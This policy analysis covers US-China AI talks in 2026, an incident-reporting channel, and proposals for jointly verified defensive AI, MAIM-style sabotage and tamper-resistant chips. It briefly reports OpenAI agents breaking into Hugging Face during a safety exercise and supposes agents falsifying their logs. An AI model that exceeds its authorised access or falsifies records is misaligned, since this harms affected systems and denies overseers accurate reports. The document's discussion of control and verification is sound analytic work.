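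None of Anthropic's named partners was a Chinese or Russian company or government. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China or Russia, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Rivals still got some benefit, because Chinese users can install Linux fixes like anyone else, but they got no help with software that only they use.

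Chinese companies have been developing their own models. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that hackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his argument that the best defence against these models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. He did not claim that the Chinese models were as good as the American ones. If they soon are, the value of restricting the American models will depend mostly on how many flaws developers have fixed by then.

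### The agreements of 2013 and 2015

Governments had tried to manage cyber conflict before AI models could do much hacking. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three lines of communication:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- Officials could ask about serious incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already passed on notices of missile launches.
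- A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cyber security coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

Regular talks stopped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but the link between the centres survived. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, reportedly the first time either country had sent such a message that way. There is little sign that the warning changed what Russia did. WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign until just before the vote. Obama later said he had seen no further tampering with the election process after he confronted Putin in person that September, before the warning was sent.

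The US-China understanding of September 2015 went further because it restricted what the two governments could do. The year before, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and the Obama administration was now threatening sanctions. On a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping agreed with Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. The agreement did not cover hacking for ordinary espionage. The two governments also promised to help each other investigate cybercrime, and planned a hotline and ministerial talks twice a year.

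Private security firms monitor their customers' networks, which provides some evidence on whether China complied. FireEye, an American firm, reported in June 2016 that the break-ins it linked to Chinese groups had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to a handful. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it partly to a reorganisation of China's armed forces and to American pressure, and thought the remaining attacks were more carefully targeted. Some of the apparent decline may therefore be due to hackers becoming harder to detect.

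The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said that China was well outside the terms of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with working with Chinese intelligence to hack companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusation. By then the United States and China were in a trade war, and China had less reason to keep a promise it had made to avoid sanctions.

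### The dialogue and the November meeting

American and Chinese officials held a first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to further government talks on AI during Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

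Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. By the time of the visit, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. According to the White House account quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two governments then established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a bilateral channel for incidents.

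China's official text, printed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical but says "AI" instead of "SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The Chinese text adds that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

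The two governments disagreed about whether the talks should lead towards global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the talks an important pathway towards AI that benefits everyone, and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A channel for reporting accidents suited both governments because it did not require them to settle this disagreement.

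Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But he warned that they should have no illusions about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide.

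Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and make sure AI always remained under human control. The Chinese account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that officials did not say what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military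 AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. By then neither appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or said that the incident channel was open.

The military understanding covers more than Biden and Xi's agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer, because someone has to decide which operations are "major". Bessent described it as a military agreement, while the Chinese account refers only to human control of AI in general. Compliance would also be very hard to verify. An inspector could find that a drone's software waits for human approval, but the owner could change the software the next day.

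### What would trigger a notice

Neither government specified in its September text what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

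Officials using Triolo's threshold might send so many notices about small intrusions that recipients could stop paying attention, while those using Chan's might not send one until people had been hurt. A government could send brief technical notices about minor intrusions and save calls between senior officials for dangerous ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

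Sisson also separated accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have some reason to report accidents, which the other side might otherwise mistake for attacks, but no reason to report their own attacks. Either government could still use the channel to report a criminal group that had attacked both countries, or to complain about an attack it blamed on the other, as the United States did with Russia in 2016.

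### Who would send it, and who would believe it

The company running an AI agent would probably learn of an accident before its government did. Triolo said each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could run the channel. The notices would also have to reach the people defending the affected computers, as the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm showed.

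Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory break into a Chinese power company, and Washington reports that it was an accident. As with launch warnings, China could not just take Washington's word for it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes an article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who sees a hotline as a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

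Washington could make its explanation more believable by listing the computers that the agents had entered, the passwords they had taken and the flaws they had used, so that China could shut them out. A government that had planned the attack would be reluctant to give up its access. The list would not be proof, since a careful attacker could reveal one way in and keep another secret. American officials also might not know everything the agents had done, especially if the agents had falsified their logs.

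Sending these details would also carry risks for the United States, because China would learn what American agents could do. China might also learn of unrepaired flaws that still worked against other countries' computers, even though neither government had intended to share flaws. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information. The governments could limit the risk by asking the software's maker to prepare a repair before they sent the full details, but this would delay help to a victim who needed it at once.

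An incident channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Specialists who already exchange routine notices might find it easier to keep talking than ministers, since taking a call can look like a political concession when a minister does it.

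### Why the channel shares only information

Under the September agreement, each government decides what to report and keeps its own models. Neither gives the other a flaw-finding tool, so the channel involves no technology sharing. Joint control, which neither government has announced, would require much more, such as a rule that an American laboratory could not restart a model after an accident until Chinese officials agreed. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

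Washington was restricting China's access to AI technology at the same time. On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Chinese leaders have less reason than Gorbachev to see a contradiction between such controls and American promises, since Washington has offered them only warnings and discussions. But the channel does not address China's fear that a superior American model will find flaws in Chinese systems, because Washington would not have to report flaws it was saving for a deliberate attack.

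The exchange on testing that Bessent expected would come closest to sharing technology. A realistic test of whether a model can break into a bank's network is also useful for training a model to do it. American and Chinese experts could avoid most of this danger by describing their methods and general results while keeping the tests secret. Each country would then have to build its own tests, and neither could check how good the other's were.

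## Proposals for jointly managed defensive AI

The US-China incident channel covers accidents but does not address the fear that one country will use advanced AI to find a way to destroy, block or disable the other's nuclear forces. Researchers have suggested several ways to manage that danger, from defences that rivals build and verify together to a promise not to protect AI data centres from sabotage.

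### How AI could weaken deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack, receive an order to launch and reach their targets. AI might help an attacker prevent all three. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that AI could reveal where submarines and mobile missile launchers are, or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that advanced AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, while superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all such work.

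A government that expects its rival to gain these abilities has a strong reason to make itself invulnerable first. The rival will see that effort as a plan to escape retaliation, so the security dilemma applies to AI research as well as to missile shields.

*AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, uses submarines to illustrate the danger. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, scientists would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of its service life.

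This thought experiment draws on real research. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and superconducting sensors are very good at detecting this. Superconductors that worked at higher temperatures would make these sensors easier to use at sea. AI has begun to help scientists look for such materials, though Pruet and colleagues reported no confirmed breakthrough.

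A submarine detector would be particularly bad to share, even though it only observes. In the worked example, a country that could keep 38 per cent of its missiles safe from a first strike could still land 200 warheads on an attacker with 180 interceptors defending its cities. If both countries had a detector that cut the surviving share to 20 per cent, only 20 warheads would land. The two sides would be equal, but each would have much more to gain by attacking first. Sharing ways to hide submarines would have the opposite effect, but each navy would have to reveal some of its best secrets.

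AGI may never give any country a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it will not. Nobody could test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the other side could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find new ways to deliver them. Goldstein and Salib are less certain, but they point out that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards and not connected to networks, and that seawater limits how well anyone can hear a submarine.

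Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, warns that a government might still attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Goldstein and Salib think a fearful government might also let more officers launch nuclear weapons, in case AI-guided drones killed its president, or build a "dead hand" system that fired automatically unless someone kept cancelling the launch. Either step would help preserve its ability to retaliate but would increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, which coded locks guard against.

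The risk of attack also depends on how suddenly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe a country that is permanently behind in AI and must decide whether to attack the leader's programme. It loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's military benefits arrive gradually, but has a much stronger reason to attack if a small lead could quickly become decisive.

### Drexler's plan for verified defences

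Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could also make every major power harder to attack. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he proposes that rivals use AI to design and deploy defensive weapons on a huge scale. Other countries could verify the limits on these weapons without learning all their secrets. In Jervis's terms, the rivals would move from the doubly dangerous world to the doubly stable one, where defence has the advantage and nobody can mistake it for offence.

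According to Drexler, governments ignore this option because they assume it is technically impossible. No state will accept domination by another, so an arms race looks like the only realistic choice. He illustrates what is at stake with these payoffs:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 95 each | State −100, rival 100 |
| State seeks dominance | State 100, rival −100 | Uncertain ("±100?") for each |

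Drexler gives the winner of an arms race only five points more than it would get from cooperating, because he expects AI to make both countries enormously rich anyway. He admits that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

Taken at face value, the table still favours seeking dominance. A state that was sure to win would get 100 instead of 95, and a state whose rival was seeking dominance would do better to compete than to lose 100 for certain. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Drexler's case for cooperation therefore depends on how likely a bid for dominance is to fail. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar table to set out the case for an AI race, which they then reject. In their table, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets nothing.

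Drexler does not calculate this, but his figures make it possible to do so. (All the arithmetic below is the author's, not his.) Suppose a bid against a cooperating rival succeeds with probability *p*, and that the state loses 100 if it fails. The bid is worth

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100.

This is less than 95 whenever *p* is below 97.5 per cent, so in that range a state that is sure its rival will cooperate should cooperate too. For example, a bid with a 90 per cent chance of success is worth 80.

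A state can rarely be sure that its rival will cooperate. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose that the average payoff is zero when both sides compete. With a 90 per cent chance of success against a cooperating rival, seeking dominance is worth 80*q*. Cooperating is worth 95*q* − 100(1 − *q*), because the state loses 100 if the rival does not cooperate. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only when *q* is above 100/115, or about 87 per cent, and few governments have ever been that confident about a nuclear rival.

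The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Confidence in the rival needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| The rival's bid also has a 10% chance of failing | 84% |
| A failed bid leads to mutual competition instead of defeat | 95% |
| Mutual competition averages −50 because it may end in disaster | 77% |
| Either side's bid has only a 60% chance of success | 21% |

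The last row is the best argument for Drexler's plan. If good defences and early detection of cheating made a bid for dominance much less likely to work, rivals could cooperate with little trust. Convincing them that an arms race is dangerous also helps, but much less. The weak point is how much leaders value winning. If a leader valued dominance at 150 instead of 100, a 78 per cent chance of success would justify a bid against a cooperating rival.

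Even an interceptor verified as purely defensive could make a first strike safer for its owner. Drexler could answer that the rivals would verify their whole forces, including the missiles needed for a first strike, and that large shields are harmless when few of those missiles remain. But *Coercive Cooperation* does not specify which weapons the two sides would build or give up, so it leaves the problem of the dangerous transition unsolved.

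Verification is another difficulty. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep the two distinguishable, for example by requiring separate hardware for military AI. Drexler is more optimistic because he expects AI to help design inspections that protect legitimate secrets.

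He recognises that governments may not see the benefits, that their armed forces are organised around winning, and that each side will fear cheating. He proposes that whichever side sees the benefits first should press the other, mostly by warning it about the arms race. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished warnings from threats. A threat is a promise to punish someone, which may not be believable if the punishment would also hurt the side carrying it out. A warning describes what will happen anyway, for example that both countries will face a growing risk of destruction.

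Drexler thinks that if a rival understood the plan was feasible and still refused it, the refusal would be a possible sign of hostile intent, and the other side would naturally arm itself further. But the rival might have refused because it did not trust the inspections, and treating that refusal as hostility would restart the arms race.

The timing proposed in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* is also risky. The paper suggests that countries could keep competing for now and switch to cooperation late in the arms race. They could then use the factories and skills they had already built up, and defence companies would have less reason to resist. But by then one country might have a clear lead, and a country that expects to win has the least reason to share its security with its rival.

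### Leaving AI projects open to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to come before anyone could build such defences. They argue that no major power will let a rival develop superintelligence unopposed, because the rival might use it for domination or lose control of it. A state that tries to gain AI dominance should therefore expect others to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

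The sabotage could begin quietly, with hackers or insiders corrupting a model during training. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think protection is impractical. Building a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies and hackers could still get in.

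They compare the situation to the ABM Treaty, under which the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. Rivals would agree to leave their AI data centres unfortified, build them far from cities, and make clear which kinds of sabotage they considered more serious. AI systems could inspect projects and report only whether those projects were creating dangerous new models, so no human inspector would learn other secrets. Joint off-switches could eventually let rivals stop a project without attacking it.

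In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr doubts that anyone would believe the threat of attack behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to attack, because there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, and a country that reached superintelligence first could probably block the attack. Mazarr also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards, because mutual assured destruction relied on retaliation, whereas MAIM requires each side to stand ready to attack first.

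Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this in their original proposal. A saboteur could start with one dangerous project instead of every data centre, and inspections would help identify it. Training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, so sabotage might pass for an accident and slow a project without starting a war. But a government cannot be deterred by attacks it mistakes for software bugs. It would have to know that its rival was able and willing to interfere, and a rival that proved this would also show the government where to improve its security.

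MAIM also conflicts with sharing cyber defences. If the United States and China helped each other fix security flaws in their data centres, they would lose the mildest forms of sabotage. A government that still wanted to stop a rival's project would have only more violent options.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr instead proposes making AI projects harder to attack, in a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would use its new abilities with restraint. They could also coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

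Most of the effort would go into resilience, which would be much like hardening missile silos. The United States would disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities so that no attacker could expect to disable them all. It would also protect its power grids and other vital systems, train people to cope with disruption and keep the ability to retaliate. China could do the same without American help or permission.

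The plan depends heavily on AI developing gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would still have to be tested and new weapons manufactured. If he is wrong and one country makes a sudden leap, its rival's promise not to attack could look like a promise to accept defeat. Mazarr acknowledges that promises alone would not be enough, and that leaders may fear a sudden leap even if none is coming. He argues that resilience and close monitoring would give both sides time to respond, and so less reason to panic.

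These measures conflict to some degree, because data centres hidden from an attacker are also hidden from a rival that wants reassurance. Mueller suggests that governments could also reward restraint, for example through agreements to share technology. A lagging country might be more willing to leave a rival's AI programme alone if it expected to receive some of the benefits, but it would have to judge whether the leader would keep its promise.

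### Guarantees built into AI chips

In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) look for a way to make such promises more believable. They propose adding a security processor to each advanced AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could show how the chip had been used, or block uses that break agreed rules. A government could then prove, without handing over its models, that it had not trained one above a certain size.

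A leading country could use these chips to support what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, a promise that its AI work will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, while still enjoying most of AI's other benefits. A treaty can restrict a known technology such as advanced missile defence even without special chips. Unforeseen technologies are harder to check for. A new way to find submarines, for example, might come out of civilian research on superconductors, so inspectors would have to monitor the country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie say this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems on guarded chips eventually do most of the research, but they still expect it to be intrusive and very challenging.

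Countries that are behind may not want to wait that long. By the time someone discovers an unforeseen weapon, these countries may be too weak to make the leader keep its word. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect them to push early for limits on the lead itself, such as caps on the computing power used to train models, or access to the leader's best models.

Guarded chips could make that access safer. China, for example, could run an American model privately on its own chips without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards, and the United States could not take it back. But the chips might not stop China from using a flaw-finding model against American software. Aarne and Petrie note that misuse often depends on what people do with a result, which a chip cannot determine from the computation alone.

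Both countries would also need to trust the chips. Like the Pakistani officers who worried about American locks, each would suspect the other of hiding something inside. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply one of two security processors, and the device would lock itself if their outputs did not match. One side's sealed case could also be put inside the other's. In their illustrative figures, the extra parts might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

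Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished chips. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, testing one chip in every thousand would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. With 100 altered chips, the chance would be only about 10 per cent. Testing at this rate might discourage large-scale cheating, since training a forbidden model would take many altered chips. But it would not adequately protect a shared model, which Aarne and Petrie warn a thief might be able to steal by breaking into just one chip.

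### Which safety research rivals can share

Developing these chips together would itself be a form of technology sharing. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judged how risky it would be for rivals to work together on four kinds of AI safety research. They considered whether the work could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone an opportunity to do harm:

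| Area | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may hide a backdoor |
| Shared protocols and standards | A country may shape the rules to suit itself |
| Shared computers and software | Partners may use them to build more capable AI, or tamper with them |
| Tests of what AI systems can do | Test methods may reveal how to get more out of a model; joint tests may expose the model itself |

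They concluded that verification and protocols were less risky to share than infrastructure and tests. Verification ranks well because it usually confirms something a country has already said. A method for proving how much computing power went into a model does not help anyone build a better one. Rivals also have a reason to develop verification methods together, since neither is likely to trust one designed entirely by the other. Protocols rank well because they mostly record what both sides already know. They could include a common definition of an AI incident, which the US-China channel still lacks.

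The ranking is the researchers' judgement and does not compare the benefits of each kind of work. It also hides large differences within each area. Designing a security processor may require detailed knowledge of the chips it monitors, but two countries can test a model for false or biased answers without revealing much.

The most serious risk in verification is a hidden backdoor that would let one country pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws, which should work fairly well for software. Aarne and Petrie warn that physical protections are harder to check, so they think rivals may need to design those together from the start and explain every choice.

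### Inspection, updates and withdrawal

Suppose the United States and China went further and ran one AI system to protect both countries' power grids from hackers. Each country would want to inspect the model for backdoors, but a close inspection would also reveal how to get past the defence. American officials had the same worry when they drew up criteria for sharing missile defence in 1986.

The two governments would also have to agree on updates, which cyber defences need often. If both had to approve every change, neither could secretly alter the system, but either could delay an urgent repair. They could let either side make emergency repairs alone, with each repair expiring after a few days unless the other side approved it, although a few days might be long enough to use an unapproved change in an attack.

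An off-switch creates a similar problem. If either government could turn the whole system off, it could do so just before attacking the other's grid, but if both had to agree, neither could quickly stop a malfunctioning system. Letting each government disconnect only its own grid would allow it to act quickly without leaving the other's grid undefended, though the system would then offer little protection against mistakes on the other side.

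Aarne and Petrie describe two arrangements for controlling AI chips. In one, each bloc would be able to disable many of the other's chips, which would give the weaker side leverage but could be extremely dangerous in a crisis. In the other, a chip would keep running as long as any one of several major states licensed it, so all of them would have to agree to shut it down.

A state might also leave or cheat. If an agreement relies only on verification, a state can stop complying at any time, but its rivals can respond as soon as they notice. If the chips enforce the rules, leaving is harder. But a state that secretly found a way around the rules could then refuse to approve changes to them, leaving its rivals' chips restricted while its own were free. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable.

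They support this with a simple model of a race between two blocs. If each bloc values winning about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in the race could keep both in the agreement. Like Drexler's payoffs, these figures are guesses about what leaders want. The model also depends on cheating being discovered soon, but a government could claim that some of its chips were missing and use them in a secret data centre.

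The usual notice period for leaving a treaty might be far too long. The ABM Treaty required six months, which was short compared with the time needed to build a missile defence. If AI made research ten times faster, as in the submarine example, a country could make five years of progress in those six months. A departing state would also keep everything it had learned about the shared system. Either the agreement would have to let the other side replace its defences quickly, or that side would be safest never depending on the shared system alone.

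### What exists in late 2026

No rival governments are publicly known to have built or tested a jointly managed defensive AI system. Drexler's verified defences are still an idea. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie described their chips as a proposed technology, and Bucknall and colleagues called work on secure hardware verification "nascent". No one has since publicly demonstrated a chip that both the United States and China would trust.

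Companies already use security processors for commercial purposes, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan publish designs that others can inspect. Aarne and Petrie think these could provide a starting point, but commercial products rarely have to withstand attacks by a determined foreign government.

Close cooperation on testing has mostly involved friendly countries. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and a wider network of institutes has run a trial exercise using British and Singaporean software. China and the United States both contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety in 2024. This required them to agree on evidence but not to share a working system.
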